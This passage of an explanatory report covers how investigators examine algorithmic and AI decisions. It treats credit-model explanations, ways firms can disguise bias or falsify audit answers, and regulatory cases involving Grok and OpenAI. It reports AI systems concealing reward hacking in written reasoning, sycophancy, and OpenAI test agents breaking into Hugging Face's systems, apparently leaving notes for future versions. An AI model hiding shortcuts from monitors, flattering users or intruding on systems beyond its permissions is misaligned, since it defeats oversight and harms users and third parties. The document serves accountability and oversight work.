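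variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but 40% of the showings go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so Meta would have to move 10% of the showings from women to men to match the eligible audience. Meta estimates users' race from surname and ZIP code.

In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets. Of the housing advertisements that Meta shows at least 1,000 times, 91.7% must have a variance below 10% by sex, and 81% must have a variance below 10% by estimated race. To meet the targets, Meta's software raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for a particular user, which changes that user's chance of seeing the advertisement.

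The measure counts how many times an advertisement is shown, not how many people see it. Suppose Meta shows an advertisement once each to 500 men and five times each to 100 women. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, the variance is zero, although five times as many men saw the advertisement. Meta could also reduce the variance by showing an advertisement less to the group that had been seeing it more, which helps nobody. Because every advertisement above the minimum size counts equally, Meta could meet the targets by adjusting mostly small ones. Imana and colleagues show that the settlement permits this, but they do not show that Meta did it.

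The researchers also ran pairs of identical advertisements, one with Meta's adjustment and one without. The adjustment reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person. The researchers' own method, which splits the advertiser's budget, reached more people in every group than Meta's and cost advertisers less.

An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checks whether Meta meets the targets. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months Guidehouse receives totals from Meta and repeats the calculations. It cannot inspect Meta's internal data and does not run test advertisements, so it could catch an arithmetic mistake but would struggle to detect inaccurate totals.

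### What investigators still lack

Chien and colleagues wanted to know where their 15 cases ran into difficulty. In May 2025, they searched legal databases for documents that repeatedly mentioned algorithms in connection with discrimination or bias. They discarded results in which "discriminate" only meant "distinguish" or the algorithm was incidental.

They identified five research gaps from these cases. Investigators need better ways to find less discriminatory models, measure disparate impact in complex systems, and work without data on race. They also need methods for tracing bias from one model to another and working with incomplete records.

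Bias can pass from one model to another, as in the case of SafeRent, a tenant-screening company whose software used credit scores to rate rental applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants sued, arguing that their groups tend to have lower credit scores and that the scores were a poor guide for tenants with public housing vouchers that guaranteed their rent. SafeRent settled for $2.28 million in 2024 and agreed to change how it screened voucher holders. An investigator who examined only SafeRent's own formula could have missed the problem, because the disparity was already present in the credit scores.

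Missing records can change the result of any of these tests. Suppose the lender in the example replaced its model in January and kept only the decisions made since then. If the new model approves 60% of men and 57% of women, investigators would calculate a ratio of 0.95 and could not tell from the records that it was previously 0.75. Most academic methods offer little help when records are missing because they assume complete access to the training data.

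Chien and colleagues want methods for rebuilding old models and for using partial samples to infer what the training data contained. An investigator could check a rebuilt model by running surviving applications through it and comparing the results with the lender's original decisions. Close agreement would suggest that the rebuilt model is accurate, but only for the kinds of applicants whose files survived.

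The 1978 guidelines offer a simpler remedy for missing data in employment cases. If an employer has not kept the required data and employs fewer members of a group than expected given the labor market, the agencies may infer that its hiring process had an adverse impact, so the employer has less to gain from losing its records.

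## Can investigators rely on a firm's explanation of its model?

Goldman Sachs could name the factors behind each Apple Card decision that New York's regulator asked about, but outsiders cannot tell how the bank worked them out. With some models, the reasons for a decision follow from arithmetic that anyone can check, but with others the firm has to choose a method of explanation, and different methods can give different reasons.

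### How a scorecard produces reasons

A traditional scorecard gives an applicant points for each characteristic and adds them up. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how lenders set these points. The lender sorts past borrowers into categories, such as ranges of credit use, and compares how common each category is among those who defaulted and those who repaid. A regression then determines each characteristic's weight.

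Suppose a lender requires 120 points and an applicant scores 80. To choose the reasons for its refusal notice, the lender can look for the characteristics on which the applicant scored furthest below a comparison group's average. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, that group could be all applicants or only those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

| | Applicant's points | Average just above pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
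|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 45 | 55 | 10 | 65 | 20 |
| Share of card limits in use | 15 | 40 | 25 | 32 | 17 |
| Age of oldest account | 20 | 27 | 7 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 122 | 42 | 127 | 47 |

If the lender compares the applicant with people who only just passed, the main problem is heavy card use, but if it compares the applicant with everyone, the main problem is late payments. So even with a scorecard, the lender has some choice over which reason it gives, but an investigator who knows which group the lender used can check the result with a calculator.

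The check is easy because each category is worth the same number of points whatever else is in the applicant's file. This also makes a scorecard crude. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that using 85% of a credit limit counts the same for someone with a spotless fifteen-year record as for someone with a two-year record and recent missed payments. A model built from many decision trees can distinguish between those two people, but it doesn't give card use a fixed number of points, so the lender needs another way to work out how much card use affected the decision.

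### Why a complex model has no single set of reasons

An attribution method divides a model's output among its inputs. The best-known methods use the Shapley value, which economists first developed to divide the revenue from a joint venture. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the formula for input i:

φᵢ = the sum, over every set S that leaves out i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

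Here n is the number of inputs and |S| is the number in S. In the simplest version, v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the values of a baseline, a real or imaginary person the firm compares the applicant with. In effect, the analyst starts with the baseline, swaps in the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each swap changes the output. The formula averages each input's changes over every possible order of swaps.

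Suppose a model has two inputs. The first is 1 if an applicant has a recent late payment and 0 if not. The second is 1 for heavy card use and 0 for light use. The model multiplies them and refuses anyone whose result is 1, so it refuses our applicant, who has both problems.

If the baseline is someone with neither problem (0, 0), swapping in the late payment first leaves the output at 0, and then swapping in the card use raises it to 1, so card use gets all the credit. In the opposite order, the late payment gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each factor one half, so the refusal notice would list both reasons.

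If the baseline is someone who also has a late payment but uses their cards lightly (1, 0), swapping in the applicant's late payment never changes the result. The late payment gets 0 and card use gets 1, so the notice would list only card use. Both calculations are correct. One explains why the applicant did worse than someone with a clean record, and the other explains why they did worse than someone with the same late payment.

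Sudjianto and Burakov found the same effect in a simulation of credit files. One applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit. The delinquency contributed most to the low score when they compared the applicant with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed. With the applicant's record and the model unchanged, credit use contributed most when they compared the applicant with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27% of their credit on average.

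There is often no neutral baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that choosing zero, the mean or the median as the baseline can fundamentally change an attribution. An investigator should therefore find out which baseline the firm used and when it chose it. A firm that chooses its baseline after a complaint can pick the one that produces the reason it prefers. It has little room to do this if it fixed the baseline in advance for every applicant.

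*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) noted that there are many ways to apply the Shapley value to a model and that they give very different results, although people justified it as the only method with certain desirable properties. Some of these ways assign importance to inputs that the model never uses. This can happen when an analyst fills in missing inputs from similar people's records. If people with short credit histories also tend to pay late, knowing that an applicant's history is short raises the expected risk score, even if the model uses only late payments. A notice that cited the short history as a reason would violate Regulation B, because the lender had not considered it.

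A firm might instead defend a reason by showing that it predicts default, but this doesn't show that the model relied on it. Suppose 10% of people with a certain record default, but the rate is 20% among those who also use their cards heavily. Heavy card use helps predict default in that group, but the model may not have used it in its decisions.

### When methods and models disagree

In 2022 Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four benchmarks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that they found a median correlation below 0.5 between the input rankings of methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The 2026 paper argues that many such disagreements are less worrying than they look, because the methods are calculating different things. It recommends checking that both methods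 explain the same output, group the inputs in the same way and use the same baseline, and then measuring each method's approximation error, because a disagreement is real only if it remains after these checks.

Changing the model can also change the explanation, even if every decision stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared pairs of models that made identical predictions, using 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of cases, the correlation between the two models' rankings of the inputs was below 0.5. The rankings mostly agreed between models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models.

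This figure probably overstates the problem for refusal notices, because the correlation gives as much weight to the order of trivial inputs as to the order of important ones, and a notice lists only the main reasons. It also does not mean that either explanation is wrong, since two models can reach the same decision in different ways. But the difference between explanations matters when a lender has deleted its model and investigators rebuild it from surviving records, because the reasons inferred from the rebuilt model may be wrong even if it reproduces every approval and refusal.

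Investigators could try to test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning it accurately reflects what the model did. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test, sufficiency, keeps only the factors the explanation names and checks whether the result stays the same. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those factors and checks whether the result changes.

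Suppose an explanation names only the late payment. If the model refuses anyone with a late payment or heavy card use, the explanation passes the sufficiency test, because the late payment alone leads to a refusal. It fails the comprehensiveness test, because the model would still refuse the applicant for heavy card use if the late payment were removed. For the model that refuses only people with both problems, the results are reversed.

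Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of an explanation can help settle which test to use. They examined a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons on refusal notices, which ranks possible sets of reasons by their average Shapley contribution. The rules and purposes of the notices justified some of the procedure's choices but left others open. A regulator could settle the open choices by rule, leaving lenders less freedom to choose a convenient explanation.

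### How a firm could hide a reason

Hwang and colleagues showed how a firm could make age look less important without changing its model. They used a model that predicts whether someone in Virginia earns more than $50,000. Age was the most important input in one person's prediction, but it fell to fifth place when the researchers sorted ages into 12 equal bands before calculating the explanation.

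The trick works because grouping makes an unusual value look ordinary. In a small invented dataset, an applicant aged 30 is unusually young, but most people are "under 50". In some of the researchers' experiments, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking. Combining white and Black people into one category could reduce the apparent importance of race to nearly zero.

Hwang and colleagues summarize cruder methods of disguising bias that earlier researchers had found. Slack and colleagues built a model that could discriminate against real people but appeared fair on other data, including the artificial records that explanation methods generate. Laberge and colleagues chose a biased sample of comparison records to make a protected trait look less important. Grouping ages is harder to recognize as cheating because analysts often do it for legitimate reasons. An investigator can counter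 this tactic by recalculating the explanation from the inputs in the form the model received them, but this requires access to the model.

### Giving auditors false answers

A firm could also falsify the model's decisions. If investigators send test applications, the firm can return different decisions from those it would give real customers. It might change a few decisions by hand or run the tests through a fairer model.

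A firm may need to change very few of its model's answers to look fair in an audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, consider an audit with 400 test applications, half from each of two groups. Changing one answer moves a group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so the firm needs to change only two answers to hide one point of the gap between the groups. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), a dishonest firm's best general strategy is to start with the real model's answers and change as few as possible to make the result look fair.

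Auditors can plant applications whose true results they already know, for instance because a real customer received the decision. But if they plant 50 among the 400, and the firm fails to recognize 80% of them, the chance of catching the two changes is only about 18%:

1 − (1 − 0.8 × 2/400)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.18

Godinot and colleagues propose making the firm answer a much larger set, say 2,000 applications, before the audit. The auditors then retrieve 400 of the answers using a cryptographic technique that hides their selection from the firm. Hiding one point of the gap across the whole set takes at least ten changes, but ten changes among 2,000 answers are as rare as two among 400, so the larger set alone would not make cheating easier to detect. The method helps because the auditors' random sample might happen to show a larger gap than the full set, so a firm that wants to be confident of passing has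 to change many more answers.

In the researchers' experiments, hiding the auditors' choices often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But that chance remained very small when one group made up only 8% of the data, even with 50 planted cases. The calculations also assume that the firm changes enough answers to be nearly sure of passing, whereas a firm willing to take a bigger risk of failing could change fewer.

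No regulator in the lending, insurance or hiring cases reported catching a firm falsifying a model's answers. Godinot and colleagues' closest real example concerns Meta's public library of advertisements. According to a 2025 Reuters report they cite, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search for scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found in Japan. The regulators saw a cleaner library, but Meta avoided the cost of checking advertisements systematically.

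### What investigators can demand instead

Regulators could require simpler models. In a linear model, each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so two analysts who use the same average will get the same reasons for a decision. But when Stephanie Kelley and her co-authors simulated a consumer lender, machine-learning models discriminated less than traditional ones. A firm can also lie about a simple model by showing investigators one scorecard while using another.

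Documents that a firm wrote before anyone complained are harder to tailor to an investigation. U.S. supervisors recently loosened their expectations for banks' model records. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

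The guidance's section on documentation is two sentences long and doesn't list which records to keep. The guidance calls a model inventory "common industry practice" and accepts that vendors may withhold their code, data or methods. It defines model risk as the possibility of adverse financial consequences, so a bank could focus on its own losses and write little about unfair refusals. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical basis, so it would not cover knockout rules like Earnest's. The regulators withdrew older material at the same time, including a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

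The guidance encourages banks to have independent experts challenge their models, to test a model before using it, and to monitor it afterwards. An investigator can demand any resulting reports. For judging a model's design, though, the guidance suggests that measures of interpretability may sometimes be more practical than examining the theory behind the model. A bank that follows this advice may document its model with the same kind of attribution that is in dispute. The records of each application that Massachusetts requires Earnest to keep would be much more useful to an investigator.

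Investigators can also demand answers under oath. Earnest was not under oath when it assured senators by letter that it tested for discrimination. The threat of a perjury charge discourages lies, but an engineer can still sincerely swear to a mistaken explanation that a poor method produced. The most useful questions are therefore narrow ones whose answers investigators can check against records: which version of the model decided this application, what inputs it received, which baseline the firm used for the explanation, and who chose it.

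The strongest check is to rerun the stored model on the stored inputs. The investigator picks the applications, preferably without telling the firm in advance, and compares the new scores with the originals. If the firm has handed over a substitute model that gives different results for 1% of applicants, a check of 300 randomly chosen applications has about a 95% chance of exposing it. Comparing exact scores is better than comparing approvals and refusals because different models can make the same decisions for different reasons.

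Once the scores match, the investigator can test the stated reasons by changing the inputs they refer to. If the notice gave heavy card use as a reason, the investigator can lower the card balances in the stored application and see how far the score moves. The result still depends on which balances are used as the baseline, but the investigator chooses them and can try several.

To rerun a decision, investigators need the version of the model used at the time and the exact inputs, including any outside data as it stood that day. If a vendor holds the model, they may need to make a separate demand to obtain it.

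### A language model's written reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a firm used one to assess applications, it could give investigators this text as an explanation of the model's decisions, and the text can be valuable evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a second model read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini on programming tasks to detect reward hacking. A model is reward hacking when it takes a shortcut that earns a good grade without properly doing the task. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than looking only at the model's actions.

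Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative, as Google found by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's safety work on its latest model, which included an analysis of a training run where a penalty for shortcuts had mistakenly applied to the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the accompanying safety report. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

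Someone who relied on the reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine at the start of training and more than one in three at the end. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, so the figures are not an error rate for its products. But they show that a developer can make a model's reasoning less reliable without intending to. An investigator should ask whether anything in training rewarded or penalized what the model wrote.

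Some models may also do more of their work without writing it down, which would leave investigators less to learn from the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it operate outside the usual sequence of written steps.

Written reasoning is better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If a model writes that it marked an applicant down for being a woman, the investigator has a strong lead, but if it never mentions sex, the investigator still has to test whether sex made a difference. One way is to submit the same application under a man's name and a woman's name, many times each, because language models can give different answers to the same question. If the model refuses the application 30 times out of 100 under the man's name and 45 times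 out of 100 under the woman's, the name probably affected the decision, even if all 200 written explanations discuss only income. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

Banks that use such models have little specific guidance on what to keep for a test like this. The April 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents (systems that act with little human direction), but it tells banks to choose suitable controls for them. KPMG reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of both. To repeat a language model's decision, an investigator would need the model version, the full instructions and documents the firm gave the model, and the settings that control how much its answers vary.

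## How have regulators responded to public failures of chatbots?

Regulators investigating chatbots have asked what the company did about a risk before people were harmed, and whether it told the truth about how safe its product was. They have mostly avoided asking why a model made a particular decision. To find out why a language model refused one loan, for example, an investigator may have to submit the same application hundreds of times.

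### The images on X

The closest match to the Apple Card posts involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, that has its own account on his social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users gave Grok photographs of real people, including children, and prompted it to undress them or put them in sexual positions. Grok produced the images, and they spread on the network. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

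The public posts were much better evidence here than in the Apple Card case, because Britain bans possession of sexual images of children, including those made by software, while a credit limit alone cannot show whether a bank broke the law. The company's share of the responsibility was still unresolved.

X initially held users responsible for illegal content made with Grok. At the start of January, its safety account said that anyone who prompted the chatbot to make such content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). But British and European law also puts duties on the platform.

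Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave the company until January 9 to explain how it was protecting British users. X met the deadline. On January 12, Ofcom (2026) announced a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, opened its own case on January 26. It also ordered X to preserve records.

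### Why the regulators asked about risk assessments

Ofcom has to decide whether X met its duties under the Online Safety Act. X must assess the risk that people in Britain will see illegal content, and must update that assessment before making a significant change to its service. It must also take proportionate steps to keep people from seeing "priority" illegal content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, and must take such content down quickly once it knows about it. Neither regulator set out to discover why Grok produced a particular image.

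The European case is similar. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require X to assess and reduce the risks its services create (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). The Commission is also checking whether X sent it a separate report on Grok before adding the chatbot's functions to the network. Platforms must submit this report when new functions have a critical impact on their risks (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

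Investigators can answer many of these questions from dated documents. Suppose that on December 1 a platform began letting its chatbot edit photographs, and that this was a significant change. If the platform wrote its first assessment of the feature on January 6, it broke the duty to assess the change beforehand, and investigators can prove this without examining the model. If it wrote one in November, they can check whether staff foresaw that people would use the feature to undress strangers in photographs, and ask what staff did about it. Massachusetts used similar reasoning when it alleged that Earnest had never tested its lending models for disparate impact.

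X's reports suggest that it is vulnerable on this point. Vergnolle found that none of its three annual risk reports under the European law mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concluded from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to assess it either way, though X might argue that Grok is a separate product. The annual reports do not settle whether X also filed the separate report on Grok, but the Commission should know, since X would have had to send it there.

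Staffing records could matter too. Vergnolle cites press coverage of internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the last quarter of that year, an estimated 83.5 million people were using Grok each month.

A risk assessment is still limited evidence, because a company can write a careful one and still release a chatbot that digitally undresses people in images. Ofcom therefore tested the product as well as asking for documents. In February it announced a "behavioural audit", in which its researchers would use X and Grok through accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.

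Before the audit in February and March, X said it had changed Grok. The audit could show how well the changes worked, but not how the chatbot had behaved in early January. To establish its earlier behaviour, the regulators depend on public posts and the records X has preserved. Ofcom began sending X legally binding requests for information in the week after it opened the case. Ofcom can fine X for late, incomplete or inaccurate answers.

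### What X changed

After the first outcry, X restricted the image tool to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but left it open to anyone willing to pay. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X* reports that X announced further measures in January under pressure from European regulators. By January 15, X had announced that the Grok account could no longer be used to create intimate images of people. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that X disputed the allegations and that California had opened a similar inquiry.

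Ofcom welcomed X's measures but kept its case open. When the European Commission opened its investigation, an official told reporters that X's steps had not convinced it. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still produced sexualized images of people on request, even when the user said the person had not consented. Regulators therefore need to check a company's claim that it has fixed a chatbot as carefully as they check a bank's explanation of its model.

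### What the law did not cover

Ofcom could investigate X much more easily than xAI. The Online Safety Act covers content that users share with one another, search results and pornography. A picture that a chatbot makes for one user, without searching the internet, is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic or the user can share it with others on the same service. On February 3, Ofcom (2026) said it therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks for pornography.

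The gap meant that the company could face different legal consequences for identical pictures, depending on whether Grok posted them on X or made them in a private chat. The law became simpler for users on February 6, when it became a crime in Britain to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent.

On February 3, Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened an investigation into how X and xAI developed and deployed Grok. It is asking whether the companies used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images. Of the three European investigations, this one comes closest to examining the model itself.

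### Where the Grok cases stand

Ofcom opened its case on X after reports about Grok, and had reached no decision by its last update, on October 14. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator found a fault in X's age checks, which in certain circumstances let unverified accounts open pornographic posts. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X corrected it immediately after Ofcom raised it.

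Ofcom then narrowed the investigation to focus on illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It set aside X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without making any finding on them, and said it might return to them if new information appeared. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

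The same update covered a different agreement, in which X had promised in May to deal faster with reports of hate and terrorist content. Ofcom (2026) announced that X had submitted its first quarterly report on that promise and met its speed targets, but those results do not cover Grok.

Ofcom promised more news before the end of the year. The Commission's case was also unresolved on December 3, according to Vergnolle, who says the US government is pressing Europe to enforce the Digital Services Act less. New York's Apple Card inquiry took sixteen months, longer than either case has been open, so the delay is not yet unusual. But although the regulators started quickly in January, the rest of the process has been slower.

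On December 2, 2026, the EU began banning AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). An investigator could test a system for such output without first judging the quality of a risk assessment. The ban applies to the AI system, so it should also cover a chatbot that never shares its images with other users.

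A week before the EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Austria, Belgium and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best answer when regulators could enforce the existing ones more vigorously. Her objection is fair for X, which the Digital Services Act already covers, but weaker for services that are not large platforms.

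### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Ofcom left Grok running while it gathered evidence. It can ask a court to block a service, but it calls this a significant intervention that it is unlikely to use routinely. Italy's data protection authority had taken the opposite approach with ChatGPT, banning the chatbot in Italy at the end of March 2023, four months after OpenAI released it.

The lawyer Wery (2023) called Italy's ban on ChatGPT hasty and poorly reasoned in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, and thought it missed the fundamental questions about AI and data protection. An early ban protects people during the inquiry, but the regulator has to defend it with whatever evidence it could collect in a few weeks.

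In July 2026 the same authority fined another chatbot company, Character Technologies, €158,000 after a fuller investigation. The company's Character.AI service lets people chat with invented characters. The authority had opened the case on its own initiative, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. It found shortcomings in the company's privacy notices, protections for minors and age checks. It also found that the company had been late in preparing a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks that its use of personal data creates for people. As in the cases against X, the authority could establish the delay from the date on a document.

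### The states' investigation of OpenAI

American attorneys general have relied mainly on consumer-protection law. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a group of states. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, and Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, both put the number of states at 42.

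That number is somewhat uncertain because the states had not announced the investigation. Reuters relied on an unnamed source and gave no number (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Under Investigation by Group of State Attorneys General, Source Says*, 2026). The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details but had received no answers when it published its story (ABC News, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms*, 2026).

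The subpoena sought documents on advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, minors and seniors, deep learning models, company policies and "model sycophancy", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true or safe.

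If a user writes that his neighbors are spying on him, a chatbot might agree and suggest ways to collect proof. Hundreds of such replies could strengthen a delusion, even if one might seem merely polite. Investigators could test for this sycophancy much as they test for discrimination. They could describe the same chest pain in two sets of conversations, with the user insisting that it is harmless in one set and fearing a heart attack in the other. If the medical advice follows the user's opinion, the chatbot is being sycophantic.

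A test of this kind would not show what OpenAI knew, but the documents could. A chatbot that flatters people may keep them talking for longer. If staff had found that their model encouraged delusions, and the company kept it that way because users came back more often, the states would have a much stronger case than they could build from conversations alone. Harvey reports that the same group of states had already written to OpenAI and four other companies in December 2025, urging them to protect vulnerable users, so OpenAI would find it hard to claim that nobody had warned it.

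OpenAI said it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and would engage with them constructively. It pointed to its system for predicting users' ages, its tools for parents and its ban on advertising aimed at children. The company had just filed confidentially to go public, and Harvey notes that it would have to disclose an investigation of this size to investors.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

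Before the subpoena, Florida had become the first state to sue OpenAI. In its complaint, filed in early June, the state alleged that OpenAI had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, and that the chatbot had given information to school shooters, offered guidance on self-harm and made young users addicted. OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek real-world support, and that it had cooperated with the police over two shootings.

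Both accounts could be true, since a long conversation can contain both a helpline number and dangerous advice. Investigators can use chat records to establish what the model wrote, an advantage they lacked in the hiring cases, where applicants often did not know that software had judged them. It is harder to establish from the records whether the person would have acted differently without the chatbot. A state that accuses OpenAI of deceiving customers can focus on what the company said about safety.

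Eight more states sued on October 14, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Iowa alleged that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt others or kill themselves, while pretending to be compassionate. Arizona said ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and at times discouraged them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). It is unclear whether any of the eight used documents from the June subpoena.

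OpenAI answered that the version of ChatGPT for teenagers has safeguards against self-harm, violence and sexual content, and that ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks. It added that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

Those figures are weak evidence against the allegations, which concern vulnerable users rather than typical ones. If one teenager in 50 spent five hours a day with the chatbot and the other 49 spent nine minutes each, the average would still be under 15 minutes. A teenager who does homework with ChatGPT in the afternoon and confides in it at night also counts among the nine in ten. The states would learn more from the distribution of use and from a sample of the longest conversations.

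In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that resolved claims by nearly every state over teenagers' addiction to social media and required stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. The new measures bound only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI has likewise said in its own defense that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

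The lawsuits also cover more than conversations. The states accuse OpenAI of giving life to "cyberhacking agents", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). California's attorney general also sued OpenAI in November, four months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety and developing models that could put the public at risk.

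## What did state investigators demand after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. No member of the public had complained. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, and on July 21 OpenAI announced that its own system was responsible, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

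The states wanted to know what OpenAI's staff had known beforehand, what precautions they had taken, and whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI had already published an account of the event, so the states did not have to spend months establishing whether anything had gone wrong, as investigators often had in the credit and hiring cases.

### The letter from 15 states

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 3. They asked him to preserve 11 kinds of records, including any recommendation for more human monitoring of tests. They warned that a court could penalize the company if it lost such records and a lawsuit followed. They also demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers, and asked it to stop the type of test that had led to the intrusion until it could show that it could run such tests safely.

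Only a court could have forced OpenAI to stop testing, so on that point the letter was a request backed by a threat. The letter's facts came from press coverage and the two companies' posts. Some of the press reports would be damaging if true. Unnamed sources had told Reuters that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that employees struggled to keep up with the data from several tests running at once.

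In their letter, the attorneys general described a single agent. California later alleged that hundreds had taken part, so a demand limited to the event they described might have missed most of the evidence.

### Alabama's 16 requests

Alabama, one of the 15 states, followed the letter with a subpoena dated August 20. It published the full text, which regulators seldom do. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) gave OpenAI until 10 a.m. on September 14 to answer 16 requests.

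| Subject | What Alabama asked for | Number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| People involved | The name of every employee, officer and agent of the company who took part in the test or was involved in the intrusion | 1 |
| Records of the test | All documents on the test and the intrusion, how OpenAI discovered it, the unreleased model involved, and every account and system affected | 4 |
| Safety measures | A detailed written description of the precautions, and the documents behind it | 2 |
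| Staff warnings | The name of everyone who had raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test, and the related documents | 2 |
| Harm done | Enough documents to establish all the damage and loss that anyone suffered | 1 |
| Other incidents | All records of other occasions when OpenAI's models entered systems or used accounts without permission, or apparently left notes for future versions of themselves | 4 |
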